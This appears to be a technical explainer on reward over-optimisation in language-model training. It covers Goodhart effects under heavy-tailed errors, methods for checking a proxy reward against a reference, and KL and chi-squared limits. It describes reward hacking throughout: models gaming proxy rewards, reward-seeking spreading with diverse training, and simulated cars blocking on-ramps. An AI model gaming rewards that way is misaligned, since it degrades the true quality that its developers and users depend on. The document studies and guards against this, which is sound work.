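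Even a perfect verifier would not correct any distortion in the rubrics. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the model trained with the strong verifier, but judges who compared answers without them preferred the original model. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and training made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. An analyst who calculated $J$ from verdicts on the criteria would miss this distortion, because the verifier's verdicts could all be correct.

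### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that errors unrelated to true value can erase all the benefit of selecting for a high score, although the experiments above might suggest that such errors are fairly harmless. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Let a response's score be its true value $V$ plus an error $X$. The theorem requires that:

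- $V$ and $X$ are independent, and $V$ has a finite mean.
- $X$ is subexponential, which means roughly that when the sum of two independent errors is enormous, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
- Extreme values of $V$ are much rarer than extreme values of $X$. Formally, $t^p \Pr(V>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ tends to zero as $t$ grows, for some $p > 1$.

Under these conditions, the average true value of the responses that score at least $t$ returns to the average of all responses as the threshold rises:

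$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid V + X \ge t] = E[V].$$

Suppose true value has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error has variance 3. The correlation between score and true value is 0.5. If the error is also normal, a response that scores 20 has an expected true value of 5, and one that scores 40 has an expected true value of 10. If the error instead follows Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but a much heavier tail, the expected true values are about 0.2 and 0.1, because a very high score almost always comes from an ordinary response with a very large error.

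Correlation predicts the result of a small training step, but it is identical in the two cases, so a developer cannot use it to foresee this loss. Fresh noise causes the same loss if a developer scores many responses once each and keeps the one with the highest score. In training, fresh noise still averages out, so the theorem matters there mainly for fixed errors. These errors are distortion, but an analyst could easily mistake them for noise because they are uncorrelated with true value.

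A KL penalty may not help when a score's errors are heavy-tailed. If errors exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, a policy can raise the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds about 1.5 points to the average score at a KL divergence of only 0.013, and more extreme errors can produce the same gain at a smaller divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no better than it. They did not prove that training would find these policies, and thought it more likely that the KL divergence would grow along with the score.

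Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Most of the scores for random and model-generated text looked roughly normal, and a search for text with extreme scores found nothing that would make the strategy worthwhile. Rewards from a verifier that awards only 0 or 1 cannot have heavy tails. They proved that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit.

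The independence assumption is harder to defend. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post that sets out the argument, notes that earlier research had shown how pursuing one goal can damage a competing one. The post was meant to show that bad outcomes were possible even without such a conflict. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors and true value are probably dependent in practice, and that dependence can remove the protection of light tails. In their counterexample, true value is normal with variance 1. Responses within one unit of the average have normal errors with variance 4, and all others have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large errors, so strong selection again gains nothing.

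Later work has narrowed the role of heavy tails but has not removed the problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the difference between measure and goal can determine whether further optimisation is useless or harmful. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for moderately heavy tails, choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ responses avoids the most extreme result under a KL penalty, because the score can then grow only slowly with $n$. This limits the score but doesn't guarantee any gain in true value.

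*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that selection can do harm even when all scores are normal. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, choosing the best of a few responses improves accuracy and choosing the best of many reduces it. With means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers, the turning point is roughly

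$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If correct answers score 3 points higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones, the highest-scoring wrong answer reaches the score of the highest-scoring correct one at about 90 responses.

The outcome of strong selection therefore depends on how score and true value are related among the highest-scoring responses, where a test set has few examples. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes measuring that relationship directly and using it to decide how many responses to select from. The method needs trusted judgments of the top-scoring responses, because the distribution of scores alone does not show whether their true value is also high.

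## Estimating gradient alignment for a trained model

A developer with trusted judgments of about a thousand responses can estimate how well a proxy reward is aligned with the goal behind it. These judgments supply a reference reward, which is a more reliable but more expensive stand-in for true value. It might come from a human expert, a stronger model or a more thorough set of tests. The simplest estimate is the correlation between the advantages that the two rewards assign to the same responses. As derived earlier, this correlation determines how much a small training step on the proxy raises the reference reward, if training can change each response's probability separately. The developer can also compare gradients directly or examine one quality of the responses at a time.

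### Correlating advantages within prompts

The estimate takes six steps:

1. Choose prompts at random from those used in training, and sample several responses to each from the current model. Fifty prompts with 16 responses each make a reasonable start.
2. Score every response with the proxy and, separately, with the reference.
3. For each prompt, subtract each judge's average score from its scores to get the advantages.
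4. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of advantages for each prompt.
5. Average the correlations over prompts.
6. Bootstrap the result. Draw prompts at random with replacement, draw responses with replacement within each of those prompts, and repeat steps 3 to 5. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results give a confidence interval.

Suppose the proxy scores four responses to one prompt at 62, 70, 74 and 82 points, and the reference scores them at 55, 71, 60 and 70. The proxy advantages are −10, −2, 2 and 10, and the reference advantages are −9, 7, −4 and 6. The products of matching entries add up to 128. Dividing this sum by both lists' Euclidean norms, $\sqrt{208}$ and $\sqrt{182}$, gives a correlation of 0.66.

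The bootstrap has two stages because we learn little about other prompts from responses to the same one. If the correlation averages 0.4 and varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.2, fifty prompts with 16 responses each give an interval of about ±0.08. Six prompts give about ±0.24, which is too wide to choose between most proxies. With only two responses per prompt, every correlation is either 1 or −1, and the average is too low. For normally distributed scores with a true correlation of 0.6, the average is about 0.41.

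The correlation is undefined for a prompt if one of the judges gives every response the same score. If that judge is the proxy, the prompt contributes nothing to training and the developer can leave it out. If only the reference scores are constant, a small step on that prompt does not change the reference reward, so the correlation should be counted as zero.

Noise in the reference also lowers the estimate. In experiments by Ye and Benton, the reference model's repeated scores for a single story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. If the true scores of stories written for one prompt have a standard deviation of 8 points, this much noise lowers the correlation by about 13 percent. The developer can measure the noise by scoring some responses twice, and correct for it. Noise in the proxy will also affect training, so instead of correcting for it, the developer should average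 the proxy's scores for each response over as many gradings as the training run will use.

### How well the correlation predicted training

Ye and Benton selected proxy rewards by this correlation and then trained models on them. They wanted to train models on tasks without a checkable answer while asking an expert to judge as few responses as possible. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote thousand-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for proposed projects in AI alignment research, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans. The proxy in each setting was the same small model being trained, acting as a grader.

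Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but used on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. The table shows how much of that gain the proxies achieved.

| Proxy reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the expert's grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Small model with a rubric based on expert gradings | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
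| Small model fine-tuned on the expert's full gradings | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For each new rubric-based proxy, they generated 20 rubrics for stories or 10 for plans, estimated each one's correlation with the expert, and trained on the average score from the best three. They used 800 responses for the story estimates and 960 for the plan estimates, in line with their finding that a clean measurement takes about a thousand. The search was worthwhile because the correlation could vary by around 0.1 in either direction between grading prompts, and it needed no extra expert judgments because every rubric graded the same responses. However, the highest of twenty estimates is probably slightly too high by chance, so a developer who needs an accurate figure for the best rubric should measure it again on new responses.

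Rubrics with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better stories, but this pattern held only among proxies made in similar ways. Prompts that included complete examples of the expert's grading could also reach high correlations, yet training over-optimised them sooner: the proxy reward kept rising while the reference reward fell. Another proxy learned to predict the expert's numerical scores without the written reasoning. Each update sharply raised its correlation, but the model over-optimised it within 200 steps each time. Proxies that also learned from the written reasoning were much more robust.

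The reference reward sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive, particularly in the later rounds of training with rubrics. The correlation also fell during training, and tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise. When Ye and Benton added up the changes predicted for each step, the total nearly always rose, even while the expert's scores were falling. Around step 560 of one run, a gradient-based estimate did predict a fall, but the actual fall was much larger.

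Ye and Benton suggest that quality can collapse much faster than it improves, because a model may suddenly start producing incoherent, invented or overlong text. A fault that appears in one response out of a thousand hardly affects the current correlation, even if it does a lot of damage once training makes it common. In the rubric runs, they therefore also collected about 100 new expert judgments every 50 steps to check whether the average score had dropped. Their evidence covers two tasks, with only one or two runs per method, so it supports using the correlation to rank similar proxies but not to forecast the size of a gain.

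The correlation can also show that a proxy has got worse before anyone trains on it. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the story grader on a small number of expert gradings, its correlation with the expert fell below its level before fine-tuning. With more data, the correlation recovered and then improved.

Estimating a correlation requires expert judgments on randomly chosen responses, because a sample chosen for disagreement would make the proxy look worse than it is. The evidence is mixed on whether judging the responses where the proxy is probably wrong is a better way to improve the reward. Ye and Benton found that examples chosen for disagreement produced no better grading prompts than random ones. Wang and colleagues replaced the model's majority vote with correct answers on a fifth of their mathematics problems. With Qwen3-4B, choosing the problems where the two sets of advantages differed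 most led to an average test score of 35.0 percent, compared with 32.2 percent for random choice. Each correct answer in their experiment fixed the reward for its own problem, whereas Ye and Benton's examples had to improve how a grader judged other stories.

### What a gradient comparison adds

The advantage correlation ignores the parameters that responses share. A gradient comparison includes them, and Wang and colleagues derived a formula that shows how. Let $s_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$, and let $K_{ij} = s_i \cdot s_j$. This number describes how much a small step that makes response $i$ more likely also raises the log-probability of response $j$. If $A$ is the list of reference advantages for a prompt and $\hat A$ the list of proxy advantages, the cosine between the two gradients is

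$$\cos\theta = \frac{A \cdot K\hat A}{\sqrt{(A \cdot KA)(\hat A \cdot K\hat A)}}.$$

The matrix $K$, called a kernel, has the same role here as $K^{-1}$ has in Budde's index for tasks that interact. If the responses' gradients have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the cosine equals the advantage correlation.

Suppose the two rewards agree about the first and last of four responses and disagree about the other two.

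| Response | Reference advantage | Proxy advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |

The advantage correlation is zero. Suppose each gradient has length 1, and responses 2 and 3 are similar enough that their gradients have a dot product of 0.5, while all other pairs are at right angles. The cosine then rises to one third. The two rewards rank responses 2 and 3 in opposite orders, but this difference has less effect because the network can hardly raise the probability of one without raising that of the other. If responses 1 and 4 are the similar pair instead, the cosine is minus one third, because the similarity now weakens the effect of a ranking that the rewards share.

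Wang and colleagues also proved how far the cosine can rise above the correlation. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio between the largest and smallest values of $A \cdot KA$ for lists of advantages of the same length. Rearranged, their theorem is

$$\tan\frac{\theta}{2} \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}\tan\frac{\theta_A}{2},$$

where $\theta_A$ is the angle between the two lists of advantages. Applying the same argument in reverse shows that $\tan(\theta/2)$ is at most $\sqrt\kappa$ times $\tan(\theta_A/2)$. With a correlation of 0.6 and a $\kappa$ of only 4, the cosine between the gradients could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88. A developer who needs to know the effect of the next step on a particular network may therefore have to compute the reference's gradient and compare it with the optimiser's actual update.

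### Cosines in a billion dimensions

Sampling noise in gradients pulls their measured cosine towards zero. The noise behaves much like a random vector, and two random vectors in a space with a billion dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine of typically about 0.00003. Suppose the true gradients of the proxy and the reference point in the same direction, but each estimate contains noise with nine times the squared length of the true gradient. If the two estimates come from separate responses, their cosine will be about 0.1 instead of 1.

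A developer can correct for this by estimating each gradient twice from separate samples. If the two estimates of the proxy's gradient have a cosine of 0.1 with each other, and so do the two estimates of the reference's gradient, then even perfectly aligned rewards would have a measured cosine of only about 0.1. A measured cosine of 0.06 between proxy and reference would then correspond to a true cosine of about 0.6.

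Using the same responses to estimate both gradients avoids the shrinkage because both estimates contain the same noise, but the result then mainly describes those responses. If the gradients of the individual responses are nearly at right angles to each other and similar in length, the calculation just reproduces the advantage correlation with more computation.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, studied why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. They used cosines to test whether some training examples push the weights back towards their values before safety training. Cosines over all the weights were close to zero, so they kept only the 1,000 dimensions that safety training had changed most. In one part of the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine was then 0.28 for examples with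 large gradients and 0.24 for examples with moderate ones. In the middle layers it remained near zero for both. Restricting the comparison makes a faint effect visible, but it leaves out other weights that training also moves.

Another shortcut is to compute gradients through the output layer alone. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, did this to compare a model's correct solutions with an expert's written solution, which added less than 9 percent to training time. On six problems, solutions that used the expert's method had an average cosine of 0.45 with the expert's text, while correct solutions that used another method averaged 0.13. This compares two texts rather than two rewards. The low figure for other correct methods shows the risk of using one expert solution as the reference, since training would favour the expert's approach over equally valid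 ones.

### Two tests of gradient alignment

Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, use gradient cosines to choose training problems. They start with a small set of trusted problems that represent the task the developer cares about. They calculate the average policy gradient on these problems, compare it with the gradient from each candidate problem, and train on the candidates with the highest cosines. They repeat the calculation every round because the gradients change as the model trains.

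One experiment with GradAlign replaced the rewards for half the problems in a mathematics dataset with coin tosses. Among the problems that GradAlign selected for Qwen3-8B-Base, 17.8 percent had random rewards at the start and 29.9 percent at step 100. For a common rule that prefers problems the model solves about half the time, the shares were 81.8 and 87.1 percent, because coin tosses mark about half of the model's answers correct. After 100 steps, the model trained on GradAlign's selection averaged 44.4 percent on held-out competition problems, compared with 37.2 percent for random selection and 15.2 percent for the difficulty rule.

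This shows that the cosine can separate signal from noise. It is a weaker test for distortion, because a systematic error has a direction, unlike coin tosses. An experiment with an unbalanced dataset is more relevant, because every problem had a valid reward but only about 12 percent belonged to the target task, a number game called Countdown. GradAlign's first selection was 92.9 percent Countdown problems. Using ten trusted problems instead of a hundred lowered the final accuracy only slightly, from 34.0 to 32.7 percent.

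GradAlign increases the computation needed for training by about 65 percent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it will choose the wrong problems if the trusted set does not represent the task. They also prove that dividing advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, preserves the expected direction of each problem's gradient when rewards are 0 or 1. They give a counterexample showing that this can fail when rewards take other values, so this step can introduce some distortion when the rewards are a reward model's scores.

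Gradient comparisons are particularly useful for rewards that do not give each response a single score, such as dense rewards, which give separate credit to different parts of a solution. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a dense reward computed by cutting a solution into six segments and generating several continuations from each cut. A segment gets positive credit if more continuations reach the right answer from its end than from its start.

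They compared the resulting update with a separate estimate of the gradient of accuracy. They first removed what GRPO could have achieved by making whole solutions more or less likely, since only the remainder is new. In four tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the remainders had an average cosine of 0.84. Two control rewards, one of which shuffled the credits within each solution, had cosines of about −0.01.

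Despite this excellent alignment, adding the dense reward with a small weight changed accuracy by no more than 3 points over the same number of steps. With a large weight, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent and ended 12.4 points below ordinary GRPO, while the cosine stayed between 0.97 and 1. Singh and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with over-optimisation, because the model moved about 30 times as far from its starting point in KL divergence as it did with the small weight. As in Baker's model, an incentive can be too strong even when alignment is good. The cosine also left out the ordinary reward for correct answers, which a large weight on the dense reward may have outweighed.

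They also calculated an index that accounts for noise. If $u$ is an update and $h$ the estimated gradient of accuracy, the index is

$$\frac{(E[u \cdot h])^2}{E[|u|^2]}.$$

The denominator is the squared length of the average update plus the update's variance. Apart from a factor of one half, the ratio is the surplus in Baker's 2002 model for a risk-averse agent with $r = 1$, with sampling noise in place of risk. The ratio is also proportional to the gain from one step of optimal size. With four continuations per cut, the dense reward scored 1.56 times as high as ordinary GRPO per update, but only 0.15 times as high per generated token, because the continuations used 91 percent of the tokens.

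The second figure predicted the result better. With equal numbers of tokens, the dense reward finished 14.3 points behind. The index also correctly ranked versions with one, two and four continuations. But when Singh and colleagues used it to extrapolate final accuracy, the forecasts were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for all five rewards they checked. Two dense rewards that needed less compute were forecast to lead ordinary GRPO by averages of 2.0 and 0.9 points, but the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0. Ye and Benton also found that single-step estimates can help rank rewards but overestimate the results of a whole run.

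### Rewriting a response to change one quality

A low correlation shows that a proxy is misaligned but not what it wrongly rewards. To find out, a developer can measure how a single quality, such as politeness, affects the reward model's scores. Comparing the average scores of polite and impolite responses would be misleading if the impolite ones also contained more typos, because the typos could account for the entire difference.

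Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, have a language model rewrite each response to change only the quality being studied. Models seldom manage this. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrected typos too, whatever it was asked to change. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite every response twice and compare the two rewrites, rather than comparing a rewrite with the original.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for politeness and 2 points for correct spelling, and scores a rude, misspelt answer at 5. A polite rewrite that also corrects the spelling scores 8, so politeness appears to add 3 points. A second rewrite makes the answer rude again but keeps the correct spelling, and scores 7. The two rewrites differ by 1 point, which is the true effect of politeness.

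Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. The rewriting model's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the quality, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of the quality. The first assumption fails if the model lengthens answers when it makes them polite and shortens them when it makes them rude, because the estimate then mixes the effect of politeness with that of length. In their experiments, the double rewrite recovered the correct effects, while single rewrites and comparisons of averages picked up incidental associations in the data.

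Making rude answers polite may also change the score by a different amount from making polite answers rude, and the average alone doesn't show this difference. Reber and colleagues recommend choosing the effect that matters for the question. For instance, to check whether a reward model would make a terse model wordier, a developer would start from terse responses.

These effects are the entries of the proxy's gradient, one for each quality. Scoring the same rewrites with the reference gives the reference's gradient, and the two gradients supply the weights that Wang and Huang's index needs. The gradients alone do not determine what training will do, because that also depends on how the model's responses vary.

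Suppose one unit of accuracy adds 1 point to the proxy and 2 to the reference, while one unit of length adds 2 points to the proxy and subtracts 0.5 from the reference. If the two qualities vary independently, each with a variance of 1 among the responses to a prompt, the covariance between the rewards is $1 \times 2 - 2 \times 0.5 = 1$, and a small training step on the proxy raises the reference reward. If length instead has a variance of 4, the covariance is $2 - 4 = -2$, and the same kind of step lowers the reference reward. This is the same calculation that related treatment effects in organisations to the cosine.

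### Traits that spread without being rewarded

A trait can become more common during training even if it doesn't affect the reward model's score. Suppose the reward depends only on accuracy, and a model tends to end its most accurate answers with a question to the user. Rewriting answers to add or remove the question would show that it has no effect on the reward. But training makes accurate answers more likely, so closing questions become more common too. To predict this, a developer needs the covariance between the trait and the proxy's advantages across the model's own responses.

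Soubki and colleagues call this effect hitchhiking and compare it with Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes. Belyaev bred the foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A hidden quality determined each response's chance of a reward, and a separate trait had no influence on it. Such a trait can spread only if some responses have it. In the simulation, it spread when it tended to accompany high quality and declined when it tended to accompany low quality.

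Soubki and colleagues track traits with the Price equation, which they describe as a way to account for changes that have already happened. The calculation requires each response's probability before and after the update. To forecast the next step, a developer has to assume that probabilities will change in proportion to proxy advantages, which again ignores shared parameters. In Soubki and colleagues' experiment with internal features, the initial correlations with reward indicated the direction of change but not its size.

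Internal features also pose a problem because an update can change how strongly the same sentence activates them, while traits of the text, such as politeness, stay the same. The full Price equation has a second term for this change. Soubki and colleagues made the term zero by training only the layers above the one where they measured the features, which would often be impractical in ordinary training.

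*Trait hitchhiking* concerns traits within a single kind of task, while *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study training on many kinds. It focuses on reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to obtain reward instead of just behaving in ways that happen to earn it. The toy model predicts that more diverse training favours reward-seeking, and that enough diversity can make it dominate even if it is very rare at first. This is because reward-seeking could covary with reward in every environment, whereas a trick that works in one environment covaries with reward only there. The result depends on the toy model's assumptions and does not measure how common reward-seeking is in real systems.

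Rare traits are hard to find by sampling. If a trait appears in one in 10,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of containing it. A developer worried about a particular trait can write prompts that provoke it, but its covariance on those prompts may differ from its covariance in training.

### Choosing a method

The methods are useful for different questions, and a developer can combine them. The advantage correlation is the least resource-intensive overall check, and rewriting can then help explain a low correlation.

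| Method | Inputs | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage correlation | Several responses per prompt, with proxy and reference scores | About 1,000 reference judgments | Effects of shared parameters, and faults too rare to appear in the sample |
| Gradient cosine | The same scores, or a set of trusted problems, and access to the model's weights | Gradient calculations, which added about 65% to training in GradAlign | Alignment hidden by sampling noise, and harm from training too hard |
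| Attribute rewriting | A named quality and a model that can rewrite responses | Two rewrites of each response, scored by the proxy and, to estimate distortion, by the reference | Qualities that nobody named, and side effects that differ between the two rewrites |
| Trait covariance | Sampled responses with proxy scores and a score for the trait | One trait score per response | Traits that nobody scored, and very rare ones |

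A developer can calculate a trait's covariance without a reference reward, but deciding whether the trait's spread is good or bad still requires a value judgment. The other three methods need reference scores or trusted problems to estimate distortion.

### Errors that the proxy and the reference share

If the proxy and the reference share errors, they can correlate strongly with each other even when the proxy correlates much less with true value. Suppose true value has a variance of 1 across responses to a prompt. Each reward is the sum of true value, a shared error with a variance of 3, and its own independent error with a variance of 1. If the errors are unrelated to true value, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.8, but the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.45.

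The gap can be larger if the shared error tends to be higher for poor responses. If the error's covariance with true value is −1 and the variances stay the same, the rewards still have a correlation of 0.67, but the proxy's correlation with true value is zero. More samples would only narrow the confidence interval around the misleading 0.67.

Two judges are likely to share errors when both are language models, since they may have learned from similar text and similar human preferences. Fine-tuning a proxy on the reference's judgments makes shared errors harder to detect, because the proxy learns the reference's mistakes along with its good judgment, and both raise its correlation with the reference. Ye and Benton's fine-tuned graders recovered the full gain as measured by Claude's scores, but human experts might not have preferred the resulting stories and research plans to the same extent.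 Yang and colleagues also relied on a single language model to judge answers both in training and on the trusted problems, but the judge could compare them with known correct answers, which leaves less room for error.

Even a simple rule for checking answers can create a shared error. Singh and colleagues' default verifier looked for an answer in a box, as the mathematics problems required, but accepted the last number in the text if there was no box. During training, models gradually stopped boxing their answers. Measuring accuracy with the same verifier would have missed this change, since it gave unboxed answers full credit. They found that a stricter verifier removed the drift without lowering accuracy.

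The developer can look for shared errors by checking a few hundred responses against a different kind of evidence. For a program, this might be whether it works for its users, and for a research plan, whether the experiment produces a clear result. If the proxy agrees much better with the original reference than with this evidence, and noise does not explain the difference, the proxy and the reference probably share an error. The check is less useful for stories, because the only other evidence is another reader's judgment.

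## How alignment changes as training proceeds

A developer estimates gradient alignment from the responses a model gives at one point in training. Further training makes some of those responses rare and others common, so the alignment can change even if both rewards stay the same. In Baker's model, where the gradients are constant, strengthening an incentive never turns a rise in true value into a fall, but this is not guaranteed for a language model in training.

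### Five answers to one question

Suppose a model can answer a question in five ways, A to E. The reward model gives its highest score to E, which is rare and the worst of the five.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.75% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 24.75% | 1 | 3 |
| C | 24.75% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 24.75% | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1% | −1 | 5 |

Let $\lambda = 1/\beta$ be the strength of optimisation under a KL penalty of $\beta$. The ideal policy described earlier weights each answer by $e^{\lambda r_p}$, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the starting model.

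| Strength $\lambda$ | Share of answer E | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.54 | 0.485 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.22 | 0.545 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.90 | 0.452 | −0.48 |
| 2 | 66% | 4.26 | −0.353 | −0.91 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while true reward rises a little and then falls below zero. The covariance formula for a small step explains why, because it applies at every point along the way:

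$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E_\lambda[r_t] = \operatorname{Cov}_\lambda(r_p, r_t),$$

where both sides use the probabilities at strength $\lambda$. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, uses this identity to show how a proxy can keep improving while true value stalls or falls. Here the covariance starts at 0.20 and reaches zero at a strength of about 0.52, where true reward peaks. The proxy ranks the first four answers tolerably well, and at first E is too rare to matter. As E spreads, the difference between E and the other answers comes to dominate the covariance.

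A developer who sampled 16 answers from the starting model would miss answer E 85 percent of the time. Among the other four answers, the correlation is 0.45 and stronger optimisation always raises the true reward. A developer who missed E would therefore forecast a true reward of 0.88 at an optimisation strength of 2, but the actual value would be −0.35.

Making E rarer delays the fall in true reward but doesn't prevent it. If E started with a probability of one in a million, true reward would climb to 0.96 at a strength of 4 and then drop to −0.95 at a strength of 8. The heavy-tailed errors described earlier are an extreme case, in which there is always a rarer answer with a larger error.

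### The angle between two reward functions

Researchers saw this rise and fall in experiments before they could explain it well. Karwowski and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found the pattern when they trained language models against reward models, though it was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that optimising a proxy is guaranteed never to reduce the true reward only if the two are equivalent up to scaling, which is also Baker's condition for zero distortion.

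Karwowski and colleagues gave a geometric explanation in 2023 of how true reward can rise and then fall as training raises a proxy. Suppose a model has three equally likely answers, with true rewards of 3, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 0. After subtracting each reward's average, the angle between the two lists is 71 degrees. The change that raises the proxy fastest moves probability from the third answer to the second, and true reward rises from 1.33 to 1.67. Once the third answer's probability reaches zero, the proxy can rise further only by moving probability from the first answer to the second, which lowers true reward to 1, below where it started.

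They turned this into a stopping rule. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the direction in which the policy is moving and the direction that would raise the proxy fastest if no probability had run out. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the two rewards. In the worst case the angles add, so true reward is certain to rise only while they total less than 90 degrees, or equivalently while

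$$\cos\varphi > \sin\theta.$$

The developer can calculate $\cos\varphi$ from the proxy alone, by dividing the proxy's gain per unit of distance by the largest possible gain per unit of distance. In the example, $\cos\varphi$ is 1 at first and 0.5 after the turn. A developer who thought $\theta$ might exceed 30 degrees would therefore stop at the turn, where true reward is highest.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent tries to reach a goal. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it also lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to stop training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle $\theta$ could fall, when the actual true reward is often still rising.

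Their angle gives every possible action the same weight, however rarely the policy takes it, so it stays fixed during training, unlike the correlation between advantages. In the example with five answers, the angle is 120 degrees, although the correlation is positive at the start. A developer following the rule would not train at all and would miss the early gain. For a language model, an unweighted angle would depend largely on strings of gibberish that the model never produces.

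### Proxies that are good under the starting policy

Laidlaw and colleagues require only that a proxy correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. They say that reward hacking has occurred if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated under ordinary driving. Optimising average speed led the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

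At a strength of 0.5 in the five-answer example, their lower bound on true reward does not quite guarantee an improvement, although true reward has risen. At a strength of 1, the bound allows for a fall of 0.74, while the actual fall is 0.03. Like the stopping rule, the bound is conservative because it must hold in the worst case.

The bound depends on the chi-squared divergence from the starting policy, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily than the KL divergence does. If the developer in the example limits the chi-squared divergence, E's probability grows roughly in proportion to its proxy reward rather than exponentially with it. True reward then peaks at 0.78, compared with 0.55 under a KL penalty. If the limit is loose enough, E still ends up with most of the probability.

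The table gives the true reward in three of their experiments, where higher is better. The glucose experiment simulates giving insulin to patients with diabetes, and its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In the language-model experiment, a larger reward model stands in for the true reward and a smaller one is the proxy.

| Experiment | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
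|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The glucose result matters for agents that work through long tasks. Giving slightly less insulin each time eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, but a penalty on actions barely discourages this because each action changes only slightly. A penalty on the situations that the policy reaches does discourage it. The two penalties are the same when a model gives a single response and stops.

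These figures are for whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward. A developer who could not measure true reward would have to choose the strength some other way and might get worse results.

### Small average errors and large losses

A reward model that is almost always right can still fail under strong optimisation. Suppose the proxy in the five-answer example gives A, B, C and D their true rewards but still scores E at 5, and that E has a probability of one in a million. The mean squared error is then 0.000036, and the correlation between the two rewards is above 0.9999. True reward reaches 0.87 at an optimisation strength of 2 but is −0.89 at a strength of 4.

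Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived the loss exactly in May 2026. An error of size $e$ multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\lambda e}$, before rescaling, compared with ideal training on the true reward. For answer E, whose error is 6, the factor is about 160,000 at a strength of 2 and 26 billion at a strength of 4. They also proved that, when rewards are bounded, the loss is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error under the starting model. The constant depends on the KL penalty, so a small average error guarantees a small loss only if the developer also limits the strength of optimisation.

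The same analysis supports averaging several reward models. If their errors cancel out on average, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the models share, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave those for future work.

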